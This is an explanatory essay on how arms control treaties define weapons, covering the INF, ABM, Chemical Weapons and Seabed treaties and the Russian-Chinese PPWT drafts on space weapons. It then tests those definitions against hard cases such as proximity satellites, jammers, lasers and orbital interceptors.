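# Defining space weapons, cyber weapons and restricted AI systems for arms control

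## What a weapons definition has to do in a treaty

In arms control, states agree to limit having, testing, placing, transferring or using weapons. It need not mean disarmament. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) observe that two states may even agree to ceilings above their current stocks, since a known maximum can ease each side's fear of a hidden build-up. Governments have reached arms control agreements covering nuclear missiles, poison gas, cluster munitions and the ocean floor. They have achieved far less for outer space and computer networks, and have only begun to ask how such limits might apply to artificial intelligence.

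A recurring complaint in these newer fields is that nobody can define the weapon. In *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, written for the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, West and Doucet (2022) drew on 56 arms control agreements. They write that more than forty years of United Nations efforts on arms control in space have largely failed, and they count definitions among the obstacles, along with competing priorities and the difficulty of checking compliance. They add that all arms control efforts meet these obstacles and that some have overcome them. The older treaties are therefore a good place to learn what a definition does.

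### The jobs of a definition

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, or INF Treaty, required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based "intermediate-range" and "shorter-range" missiles (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). Those terms bind neither side until the parties agree which missiles they cover, so a definition must first settle that.

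Inspectors also depend on the definition, because they have to know whether to count the canisters and airframes they see in a depot. The two governments settled this in advance. A canister of the type used to launch an intermediate-range ballistic missile counts as a complete missile unless its owner proves that it holds none. The airframe of a cruise missile (an unmanned craft that flies on wings for most of its path) counts as a whole cruise missile. If either side has tested or deployed one missile to deliver a weapon, every missile of that type counts as a weapon carrier, so inspectors don't have to examine each one.

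A definition must also make clear what each party may keep, because a government that cannot tell which of its programmes a treaty would allow has a good reason not to sign it. The INF Treaty did not apply to missiles that a party developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the earth's surface. Each side could also have up to 35 launchers for research rockets, provided they were fixed, above ground and at listed sites. The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

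These jobs conflict. Broad wording reassures a party that fears cheating, but it also bans equipment that every party wants to keep. Wording precise enough to exempt that equipment may depend on something inspectors cannot see, such as how a general plans to use it.

### Dual-use, and two ways to get a definition wrong

The tension is worst for dual-use items, meaning objects, software or knowledge that serve both civilian and military purposes. Chlorine is the standard example. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body for chemical arms, lists it as a choking agent, yet industry uses it in enormous quantities and waterworks disinfect drinking water with it.

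A definition can be over-inclusive, catching things the parties want to keep, or under-inclusive, missing things they want to limit. Drafters can test for both problems by listing some objects, deciding whether the treaty should cover each one, and checking whether the wording does. Suppose negotiators want to ban chemical weapons and have two drafts. Draft A covers "toxic chemicals loaded in a munition". Draft B covers "any chemical that can harm people through its toxicity, and any ingredient for making one".

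| Object | What the parties want | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell filled with the nerve agent sarin | Ban | Caught | Caught |
| Chlorine cylinders at a waterworks | Keep | Spared | Caught (error) |
| Chlorine cylinders that an army holds for release upwind of a town | Ban | Missed (error) | Caught |
| Two ingredients of a nerve agent, in separate depots, for mixing inside a shell | Ban | Missed (error) | Caught |
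| A few grams of sarin in a laboratory that tests gas masks | Keep | Spared | Caught (error) |

Each draft classifies three of the five objects correctly, but the errors differ in kind. Draft A leaves two ways to cheat, while Draft B would force the waterworks to close. The chemical and the cylinder are identical in the two chlorine rows, so no description of the object can distinguish one case from the other.

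### Five ways to draw the line

The simplest way to define a weapon is by a measurable parameter. The INF Treaty classed a ground-launched missile as shorter-range if it could fly from 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and as intermediate-range if it could fly more than 1,000 and up to 5,500. The negotiators also had to specify how to measure range. For a new type of ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, they used the maximum range to which its owner had tested it. For a new type of cruise missile, they used the farthest it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. Range was a proxy measure, a measurable quantity used in place of the property that causes concern. The ban covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, so inspectors did not have to establish which kind of warhead a missile was meant to carry.

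The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres worked for years. According to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the parties had eliminated all declared systems by 31 May 1991. But a numerical limit has weaknesses. A missile with a range of 499 kilometres stayed lawful, and parties that agree on the limit can still disagree about whether a missile breaches it. In each of its yearly compliance reports from 2014 to 2018, the State Department found that Russia was violating the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia did not dispute the limits but denied that the missile breached them, and both countries left the treaty in 2019.

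The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention (signed in 1993) dealt with the chlorine problem by defining chemical weapons by purpose. Article II, in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, medicine and research; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. This wording correctly classifies all five objects in the table above. It also covers chemicals that a list would miss. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the convention's Schedules, which list chemicals for inspection and do not define the weapon. According to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist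 disarmament site The Trench, the drafters also wanted to cover chemicals that nobody had yet developed.

Because inspectors cannot check intentions, the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts chemicals held for permitted purposes only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A few grams of sarin would be consistent with testing masks in a laboratory, but several tonnes would not. The test also depends on use, since police may fire tear gas at a riot but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. Reinhold and Reuter report that by the summer of 2023 the OPCW had announced the elimination of all declared stockpiles. A purpose test depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also restricts biological material to civil purposes, but Reinhold and Reuter note that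 it has no specific provisions for verification and that an attempt to add them failed in 2001.

A rule based on location demands much less of the parties. Under the Seabed Treaty of 1971, as reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, they undertake "not to emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. The ban also covers launching installations and other structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". It prohibits fixing a warhead to the seabed but not carrying the same warhead overhead in a submarine. Any party may check compliance by observing what others do on the seabed, provided that it does not interfere. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban all military activity there, including the sensors that track submarines. The United States wanted to keep those sensors, and the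 narrower rule let it do so. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", and the parties did not need a definition to keep such weapons off a seabed that had none.

A fourth approach is to define a weapon by its effect on the victim. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons, which defines permanent blindness as an "irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision" that is seriously disabling (United Nations, 1995). Serious disability means sight worse than 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal vision can read at 200 feet.

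A weapon's effect appears only after someone has used it. Reinhold and Reuter object to defining cyber weapons by target, purpose and damage for this reason: analysts can apply such definitions to malicious software only after an attack, which is too late for arms control meant to prevent one. The laser protocol avoids the problem by prohibiting laser weapons specifically designed to blind. Article 3 excludes blinding that happens as a side effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, in Laser Focus World, reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the text to read "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited." That wording would have covered any laser used to blind people, whatever it was designed for. The version that states adopted let armies keep their other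 lasers but required them to take precautions.

The last method classifies an object by what it has demonstrably done. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 capped the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to shoot down each other's long-range missiles. Air defences against aircraft use similar interceptors and radars, and both countries meant to keep those. Article II, in the copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, therefore covers interceptors that are built and deployed for an ABM role "or of a type tested in an ABM mode". In Article VI the parties promised not to test other missiles, launchers or radars in that way. Each side watched for violations with its own satellites and other remote sensors, and missile tests are hard to hide from them.

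The phrase still needed a definition. On 7 April 1972, the US delegation gave examples of what it would count, in a statement that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*. The examples included a flight test against a target that moved like a strategic missile and a test flight to an altitude that made no sense for hitting aircraft. This was only the American reading, and the two countries did not agree on a common one until 1 November 1978, according to the dates in the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts*. The agreed text, the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission Agreed Statement*, is named after the joint body that the treaty had set up to handle such questions. An interceptor now counted if an ABM radar had guided it in an attempt to hit a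 strategic missile, whether or not it hit, or if it had flown from an ABM launcher under such a radar's guidance. The agreed text left out the American altitude criterion. A launcher counted once it had fired an ABM interceptor. Early-warning radars and radars that track objects in space did not count.

Even this did not last, and in 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed further statements to separate ABM systems from defences against shorter-range missiles, which had improved in the meantime. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American advocacy group, credits the treaty with contributing to strategic stability until the United States withdrew in 2002. This history suggests that a test of demonstrated use can work for decades if the parties keep a standing body to revise it.

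Each of these treaties uses more than one method. The INF Treaty's range rule for new ballistic missiles is based on demonstrated use, while its exemption for interceptors depends on their purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a numerical threshold, excluding plants that can make less than one tonne of a listed agent from its definition of a production facility. The ABM Treaty's agreed statements limited large radars outside the permitted areas to a product of power and antenna area of three million watt-square-metres, with exceptions for tracking objects in space and for verification. The State Department explained in 1972 that this would stop such radars from becoming the base for a nationwide defence. West and Doucet find that most agreements also combine limits on hardware with limits on behaviour. Limits on behaviour, or conduct rules, govern what states may do whatever equipment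 they use.

### Who negotiates the wording

Three kinds of United Nations forum recur in these efforts. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, with 65 member states, is the standing body for negotiating multilateral arms treaties. It produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a late draft, filed under a Conference document number in the UN digital library, already contains the purpose test. The First Committee of the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, deals with disarmament and international security. It sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly by majority vote, but these do not bind states as a treaty does. Groups of governmental experts are smaller, often 15 to 25 people nominated by governments. The Assembly asks them to study a subject and report, and they cannot make law. For some subjects the Assembly has instead set up an open-ended working group, which any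 member state may join.

The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, as expert groups usually do. Consensus means that no state formally objects, so a single delegation that dislikes a definition can hold up the whole text. In the UN General Assembly, it can only vote against. The Assembly approved the Seabed Treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, with El Salvador and Peru opposed and Ecuador and France abstaining. Under a consensus rule, either opponent could have stopped it. When Russia and China brought their draft treaty against weapons in space, the PPWT, to the Conference in 2008, any member could block it over its definition of a space weapon.

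## Attempts to define a space weapon, 1978 to 2014

When Russia and China submitted the PPWT in 2008, governments had been arguing for thirty years over what counts as a space weapon. They disagreed mainly about where an object has to be to count, and whether its purpose or its capabilities make it a weapon.

### Cold War drafts

In June 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on anti-satellite weapons, which destroy or disable satellites from the ground, the air or orbit. The United States halted the talks the following year, after three rounds. According to *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space* (1991), a guide from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the United States judged that nobody could yet solve the problems of verification.

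The two sides had also disagreed about the Space Shuttle, the reusable American spacecraft then under construction. It was to carry a mechanical arm that could collect satellites for repair or return. Soviet negotiators feared that the arm could also collect Soviet satellites and wanted the shuttle to count as an anti-satellite system, but the Americans refused. The Soviet side was in effect proposing a capability test, which classifies an object by what it can do, whatever its maker intended. A purpose test would have classified the shuttle as a transport vehicle.

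In 1981 the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that would have banned stationing weapons of any kind in outer space, including aboard reusable crewed vehicles, but did not define "weapon". Britt (2024), in *The PPWT and Ongoing Challenges to Arms Control in Space*, traces the scope of the later Russian and Chinese text to this draft, which covered weapons in orbit but not those on land, at sea or in the air. A second Soviet draft, in 1983, also covered weapons based there. Parties would have had to destroy any anti-satellite systems they had, build and test no new ones, and stop using crewed spacecraft for military purposes. The last requirement would have restricted how the shuttle was used, so nobody would have had to decide whether the shuttle itself was a weapon.

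In March 1983 President Reagan launched a programme to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. Those missiles spend most of their flight in space, so the defences would have to work there too, and fears of an arms race in orbit grew. In 1984 the General Assembly called for a committee on the subject by 150 votes to none, with only the United States abstaining. The Conference on Disarmament set one up in 1985, and it lasted until 1994, according to the timeline in *PPWT*, by the Chinese foreign ministry official Liu. The committee could discuss the subject but had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Several Western delegations wanted to keep that limit, and West Germany argued in 1989 that a hurried agreement would suffer from a "lack of technical and juridical precision and imprecise definitions".

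Italy had already set out the main choices in 1982. Its delegation asked whether an anti-satellite system meant only a weapon specifically designed to damage satellites, or also any weapon deployed or tested in that role. The ABM Treaty had used the testing criterion for missile defences. Italy also asked whether jamming a satellite's signals, blinding it with a laser or moving it out of its orbit should count.

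Delegations also had to distinguish weapons from the military satellites already in orbit. France argued in 1984 that completely demilitarising space was unrealistic, and it wanted to protect military activities that helped monitor disarmament agreements. In 1985 China said that states should deal with weapons first and eventually limit and prohibit military satellites as well.

In 1986, Venezuela proposed a definition of "space strike weapons" that covered offensive and defensive devices on land, in water, in the air or in space. The devices could use any scientific principle, from conventional explosives to lasers and particle beams, but their targets had to be in outer space. The definition therefore left out satellites that could fire at the ground, which China had asked to include the year before. UNIDIR observes that the wording avoided the dispute over which devices are defensive because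 it relied on a device's technical characteristics and destructive power.

In 1988 Venezuela tried again, with a proposed amendment to the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. The new wording covered any offensive or defensive device "capable of destroying or damaging" an object in space from anywhere, or an object anywhere from space, and any device capable of intercepting ballistic projectiles. This closed the gap in the first version but made the definition too broad. The interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed the two superpowers to keep would have counted as space weapons, even those that never left the atmosphere. UNIDIR adds that the word "capable" would presumably also cover some weapons that could reach satellites but were not built for use against them.

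East Germany took the opposite approach in 1989, with a definition that Bulgaria, China, Hungary and Sri Lanka also put forward. It defined an anti-satellite weapon as a device, wherever based, that was "specifically designed and intended" to destroy or damage space objects or to interfere with how they work. The definition covered interference, which settled one of Italy's questions, but it left out any device that could do the same damage without having been designed for it. A separate study for UNIDIR tried to combine the two approaches. It counted devices designed to attack objects in space, or from space, and then added any other device with the "inherent capability" to do so. That addition makes the purpose test redundant, since a device that can do the damage qualifies whatever its purpose.

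### The PPWT and its two versions

Russia and China returned to the problem after the committee lapsed. They and five other states submitted an outline agreement in 2002, and by August 2004 a Russian diplomat was promising an informal paper on terms and definitions (Lewis, 2004). The full draft treaty followed in 2008 and a revised text in 2014.

*Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (Rocca, 2008), which contains the analysis that the American ambassador submitted to the Conference, quotes the main clauses of the 2008 text. The source for the revised text is the official UN translation in *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014), which the Russian and Chinese ambassadors submitted.

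| Point | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outer space | More than 100 km above sea level | No definition |
| Weapon in outer space | A device placed in space and "specially produced or converted" to attack | An "outer space object" or a component of one, "produced or converted" to attack |
| Use of force | Hostile actions, including temporary disruption and deliberate changes of orbit | Actions "intended to inflict damage" |
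| Threat of force | The threat of such actions | The "clear expression" of an intention to commit them |
| Satellites that the ban on force protects | Outer space objects in general | Objects of parties to the treaty |
| Handling of violations | The treaty's own organisation takes steps to end them | That organisation may refer them to the General Assembly or Security Council |
| Amendments | Simple majority | Consensus |
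| Verification | Possible later protocol | Possible later protocol |

The 2014 draft defines an "outer space object" as "any device placed in outer space and designed for operating therein". Only such an object, or part of one, can be a weapon under the draft, and only such an object can be the target of a use of force. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT*, a critical commentary, calls the term superfluous and confusing because two older space treaties already have a working definition of "space object". The new definition may also leave a small loophole, because the owner of a conventional warhead waiting in orbit could say that it was designed to operate on the ground. The words "or component thereof" should defeat that argument as long as the warhead is attached to a satellite.

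A "weapon in outer space" is an outer space object or component "produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt the normal functioning" of other objects, whether in space, on the Earth's surface or in the atmosphere. The definition therefore includes weapons aimed at targets on the ground, as China had wanted in 1985. It also covers devices made to kill people or to harm parts of the biosphere on which people depend. A satellite built to jam another satellite's signals is a weapon too, because the disruption need not be permanent. The phrase "any principles of physics", like Venezuela's reference to any scientific principle, prevents a state from exempting a laser on the grounds that it fires no projectile.

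The phrase "produced or converted to" makes the PPWT definition a purpose test. The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses a purpose test, but inspectors can check it because the types and quantities of chemicals must fit the permitted use. The PPWT has no equivalent check, and it is hard to see what such a check would measure, because a single satellite may be enough for an attack. "Converted" is also unclear. It plainly covers new hardware, but a government could also use a civilian satellite to attack a nearby one after changing only its software or its orders, and the draft does not specify whether either change is a conversion.

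Removing "specially" probably widened the definition a little. Under the 2008 wording, the owner of a satellite with civilian and military uses could argue that it was not specially produced for attack. That argument is harder to make under the 2014 wording, although neither text settles how to treat an object with two purposes.

Britt calls the definition constricted and imprecise, and points out that any satellite with a radio antenna can jam the satellites near it. This overstates what the draft covers, because an ordinary communications satellite is not produced for jamming and so is not a weapon under the text. The objection is sound as a point about enforcement, though, since an observer would see much the same antenna on a communications satellite as on one built for jamming.

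Under the draft, a device is "placed in outer space" if it circles the Earth at least once, follows part of such an orbit before leaving it, or is "permanently located" in space or on another celestial body. The second condition covers a weapon that enters orbit but comes down before completing a circuit. The definition does not cover long-range missiles because they never enter orbit, even though, according to UNIDIR, up to 80 per cent of a ballistic missile's flight takes place in space in some cases. For the same reason, it does not cover a missile that flies from the ground straight into a satellite.

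Two English versions of the 2014 draft *Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons in Outer Space* define "placed" differently. The UN version has "permanently located", while the version on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has "placed at any location in outer space". The ministry's wording is broader and could cover a device that stays somewhere in space only briefly without orbiting. It is also circular, since it uses "placed" to define "placed". Negotiators would have had to choose between the two, because Article XIII makes the English text as authoritative as the Russian and Chinese ones.

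Because the text included this orbital test, the sponsors lost little by dropping the 100-kilometre boundary. According to UNIDIR, a UN legal subcommittee had failed to agree on where space begins after more than two decades of discussion, and the Soviet Union had proposed a boundary no higher than 110 kilometres. UNIDIR also cites an estimate that objects can orbit the Earth without power only from about 100 kilometres up. A device that completes an orbit is therefore in space under either proposal, and the 2014 text avoids the dispute.

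The changes to the definition of "use of force" matter more. The 2002 outline did not cover temporary effects. The 2008 draft added them, along with deliberate changes to a satellite's orbit. Rocca called both additions significant departures and gave radio jamming and the dazzling of optical sensors as examples of what they would cover. In 2014 Russia and China removed both, leaving the definition as "any action intended to inflict damage on an outer space object" under another state's jurisdiction or control.

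The 2014 draft therefore treats interference from orbit and from the ground differently. A satellite built to jam other satellites is a weapon, and no party may place it in orbit, but a ground transmitter that causes the same interference is not a weapon in outer space. Using the transmitter is probably not force either, since jamming normally leaves the satellite undamaged. Pushing another country's satellite into a useless orbit might also not count as force, unless the parties agreed to call the loss of its function "damage". The draft makes one exception for deliberate damage, which is not force if a state requests it under a special agreement to stop the uncontrolled flight of its own satellite.

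Article II of the 2014 text forbids force against the outer space objects "of States Parties". Another objection, made in a commentary in The Space Review, is that this wording could leave the satellites of all other states open to interference. The 2008 draft had no such limit. The UN Charter's general ban on the use of force would still protect states outside the treaty, but the treaty's more specific rule would not.

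### American objections, and the replies

The United States analysed both drafts. Rocca gives the 2008 analysis in full. The Conference issued the analysis of the revised draft as document CD/1998, which Gandenberger summarises in *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting* (2014). The sponsors answered questions about the first draft in a 2009 working paper and submitted a joint written reply on the second in September 2015. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears from the Chairman-Designate of the First Committee* (2015) records how the two sides presented their positions on the day of the reply.

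The 2008 analysis describes key wording as vague, but most of its questions concern "threat", "hostile" and self-defence. It raises no specific objection to the definition of a weapon. It interprets that definition as a ban on every weapon in orbit, whatever its mission or technology, including interceptors and lasers for missile defence.

**Ground-launched weapons.** The United States objected that the draft treaty would let a party develop, test, build and deploy anti-satellite missiles on land, at sea or on aircraft. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. Britt says the test produced an estimated 35,000 pieces of debris. Rocca argued that the 2008 draft would have permitted this test, because it banned only "hostile" actions and a state is not hostile to its own satellite. The 2014 version clearly permits such a test, because it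 bans force only against objects of "other States". In September 2014 the American ambassador Robert Wood called ground-based systems "the most pressing existing threat to outer space systems", as Foust, a journalist at SpaceNews, reported.

China agreed in 2015 that the draft did not directly ban anti-satellite weapons on land or at sea. According to UN Geneva, its delegation said that the treaty was preventive and "aimed at actions rather than weapons themselves". This reply is partly persuasive, since Article II forbids damaging a party's satellite from anywhere, including the ground. But in making it, China conceded the American point about possession and testing. China had asked for much more in 1985, when it wanted a ban on developing, testing, producing, deploying and using any space weapon, and the destruction of existing ones.

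The American position had a weakness too. The analysis that criticised the omission also stated that for nearly three decades Washington had considered a ban on ground-based anti-satellite systems impossible to verify. Russia and China therefore could not have satisfied the United States by adding such a ban.

Both versions of the draft treaty ban placing weapons in space, but neither bans building them and keeping them in a warehouse. The United States warned of a "break-out", in which a party builds up a lawful stock and then deploys it quickly. Rocca added that a party could test a space weapon without placing it in space, by launching it on a suborbital path and aiming it at a cooperative target. Under the 2014 text, a party could also withdraw on six months' notice.

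China's distinction between actions and weapons is the only answer on record from the 2015 meeting, and it does not remove the danger. But placement bans do not ordinarily limit stocks, and the Seabed Treaty, for example, does not limit stocks of warheads. The American objection is strong only if states expect to want weapons in orbit and could put them there faster than others could respond. Neither side at the Conference addressed how quickly states could do so.

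Article V of the 2014 draft recognises the need for measures to verify compliance and adds that these "may form the subject of an additional protocol", but it does not oblige anyone to negotiate one. China told the Conference in 2015 that the treaty could be effective without inspections and that a protocol could follow. The American delegation answered that it could not support leaving verification to later protocols. The Space Review had similarly complained in 2014 that a state would have to bind itself to the treaty before it could read the details of verification.

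The United States had the stronger argument, because a definition that depends on purpose needs checking more than most. An observer can see that a satellite is in orbit but may be unable to tell why someone built it. The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it is to add inspections to a treaty afterwards. Britt describes research suggesting that, in theory, close examination by four surveillance satellites could reveal what another satellite does. He adds that no state or organisation can do this now or will be able to in the foreseeable future, and that an owner might disguise a weapon.

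The United States again objected to more than the text. Rocca said that nobody could devise an effectively verifiable ban on weapons in space, and noted that Russian officials had called verification of an anti-satellite ban unrealistic in February 2007. If she was right, finishing the protocol first would not have helped.

**Threats and self-defence.** In 2008 the United States asked whether developing an anti-satellite weapon, destroying one's own satellite or flying close to another country's would count as a threat. The 2014 draft settles most of these questions by requiring a "clear expression in written, oral or any other form" of an intention to inflict damage, so developing a weapon is not enough by itself. It is still unclear whether a close approach would count, since a government could claim that the manoeuvre was itself a clear expression of intent.

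The 2014 text did not improve the self-defence clause. The American analysis had raised the possibility that a party could destroy a satellite, call it self-defence and still comply. The new text still preserves the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, and now mentions collective as well as individual self-defence. The Space Review noted that China had strongly objected to a similar reference in a code of conduct that the European Union was promoting. The American concern was fair. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention give up chemical weapons under all circumstances, including self-defence, and the PPWT could have included an equally clear rule for attacks on satellites.

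Russia and China gave way on enforcement and amendment in their 2014 draft. The United States had called it unacceptable for a new organisation to have an undefined power to end violations, or for a simple majority to amend the treaty. The 2014 draft sends unresolved disputes to the General Assembly or the Security Council and requires consensus for amendments. These changes fit the Russian official Yermakov's promise that the new text would reflect observations from interested states.

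The United States still objected to the draft after these concessions. Wood told the Conference in September 2014 that it "remains fundamentally flawed", according to Foust. The 2008 analysis had concluded that new limits on space systems were not in the national security interests of the United States, but Wood no longer rejected the idea of a treaty outright. He said that his government would consider proposals that were equitable, effectively verifiable and good for the security of all nations, though it had not yet seen a legally binding proposal that met these criteria.

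## Satellites and missiles that are hard to classify

None of the drafts written between 1981 and 2014 became a treaty, so nobody had to apply one to a real spacecraft. Negotiators can still test the wording on equipment that exists or is close to launch by asking whether its owner built or converted it for attack (purpose), whether it could carry out an attack (capability), whether it is in orbit (location), and whether it has destroyed, damaged or disrupted something (effect).

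### Close approaches and robotic arms

Satellites that inspect, repair or refuel other satellites all approach their targets in the same way. They enter nearly the same orbit as the target, so that the two travel side by side, and then close the gap with short bursts from their thrusters. According to *Checkmate?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, an operator can use such an approach to photograph a satellite and judge its capabilities, listen to or interfere with its signals, or damage it.

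In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite. Its operator, the Finnish company ICEYE, passes data from its network to Ukraine's armed forces. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a report by Axios, gave the closest distance as about 540 metres, citing the tracking company LeoLabs. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* relied on another tracking service, which put the distance at 26 metres. The Insider found no sign that the Russian craft had affected ICEYE-X36.

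Some analysts thought the manoeuvre could have been a rehearsal for an attack, according to *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In MeriTalk's *Space Force Chief Keeps Orbital Weapons Details Under Wraps*, General Douglas Schiess, who heads the US Space Force, described it as a way of telling others that Russia has a capability. Axios noted that closeness alone does not prove an intention to attack. Cosmos 2612 is plainly a weapon by capability, since a satellite that can hold position so near another can also ram it, but only its owner knows whether it is a weapon by purpose.

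Occasionally a satellite's behaviour gives better evidence. In July 2020 a small object separated from the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 at between 140 and 186 metres per second (roughly 500 to 670 kilometres an hour), according to The Space Review. An inspection satellite has no obvious use for that speed. The Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that surveys these weapons every year, regards two such releases as a sign that some of Russia's close approaches are weapons-related. However, this evidence came only after the release.

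A debris-removal craft has to reach its target, grip it, and drag it into an unused orbit or down into the atmosphere to burn up. In 2007, a spacecraft in the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Orbital Express experiment seized another with a robotic arm, without human control. Reuters reports that Chinese spacecraft have latched onto other Chinese satellites and moved them into different orbits. The same equipment would work on a foreign satellite, and Soviet negotiators had feared that the Space Shuttle's arm could be used that way.

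The 2014 PPWT would not count such a craft as a weapon unless someone had produced or converted it for attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, also warns in its 2025 threat assessment (reproduced in The Republic of Agora, 2025) that observers could easily mistake commercial servicing, inspection and debris removal for hostile operations.

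### Jammers and lasers

A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting on the frequency that the receiver uses. The United States fields three acknowledged systems for jamming satellites, all on the ground, according to the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times. They work against communications satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation.

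The power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer in orbit near its target has an advantage over one on the ground. Other things being equal, a transmitter one kilometre from a geostationary satellite delivers about 1.3 billion (36,000²) times as much power to it as the same transmitter would from the ground directly below. A communications satellite could therefore jam a close neighbour with its ordinary antenna, as Britt's objection to the PPWT implies.

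The Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* says China may have sent an experimental satellite to geostationary orbit to practise jamming. Such a satellite would count as a weapon under the PPWT only if China had built or converted it to disrupt other satellites.

In a SpaceNews piece on the 2008 draft, Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, argued that states were far more likely to use jamming and cyber attacks than to blow satellites up, because destruction is indiscriminate and its effects last for years. He also thought these milder methods would be very hard to fit into any workable definition of a space weapon.

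Ground-based lasers raise a similar difficulty. A ranging laser measures a satellite's distance by sending short pulses to it and timing the reflection. A dazzling laser shines into the optics of an imaging satellite and swamps its sensor, and a strong enough beam may ruin the sensor permanently. Both uses require a laser, a telescope to aim it and accurate tracking. Russia's mobile Peresvet system is designed to dazzle satellites. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), France and Germany have shown interest in lasers as anti-satellite weapons that do not destroy their targets.

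Drafters of an effect test would have to decide when interference becomes damage. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers set such a limit for human eyesight using the Snellen chart. No treaty sets an equivalent limit for a camera in orbit.

### Interceptors on the ground and in orbit

Missile defences use interceptors launched from the ground or ships, which destroy warheads by colliding with them and do not enter orbit. Some of these interceptors can also reach satellites in low orbit. In 2008, the US Navy used one launched from a ship to destroy a failing American reconnaissance satellite. The government said that the satellite's toxic fuel would be dangerous when it fell to Earth.

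A missile-defence interceptor is not designed to attack satellites, but it can destroy them, as one did in 2008. Krepon doubted that any externally visible difference could reliably distinguish these interceptors from anti-satellite weapons. The effects of destroying a satellite are easier to see. In November 2021 Russia hit one of its own defunct satellites with a ground-launched missile, producing more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

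The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme. Satellites would carry the interceptors and release them at missiles in flight. The system would need a great many satellites because they keep moving around the Earth in low orbit, so only a few would be near any launch site at a given moment. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years, with a layer of 7,800 interceptor satellites accounting for about 60 per cent. Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, said in September that the interceptors had gone from first contract to "flight-ready hardware" in less than a year, as Smith (2026) reported in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*.

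Under the PPWT these interceptors would be weapons, because they would be in orbit and built to destroy other objects. Rocca read the 2008 draft the same way. Whether they are also anti-satellite weapons depends on the definition. Victoria Samson, who directs the Secure World Foundation's work on space security, points out that they "can point up as well as point down", so a capability test would include them. A definition like East Germany's of 1989, which required that a device be designed and intended for use against space objects, would probably exclude them.

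### What each test gets wrong

| Object, with a real example | Purpose | Capability | Location | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite that approaches others (Cosmos 2612) | Unknown | Weapon | In orbit | No visible effect |
| Craft with a robotic arm (Orbital Express) | Not a weapon | Weapon | In orbit | No harm |
| Communications satellite with a strong antenna | Not a weapon | Weapon at close range | In orbit | Only if it jams |
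| Laser on the ground | Peresvet is a weapon; a ranging station is not | Weapon if strong enough | On the ground | Depends on whether dazzling counts |
| Missile-defence interceptor launched from a ship (2008) | Not a weapon | Weapon | On Earth | Destroyed a satellite |
| Golden Dome interceptor | Weapon | Weapon | In orbit, once launched | None yet |

If negotiators want to limit equipment for attack but keep inspection, repair, debris removal, communications and ranging, the capability test is far too broad. Every object in the table could count as a weapon under it, so a state that accepted the test would have to give up civilian services or violate the treaty from the start.

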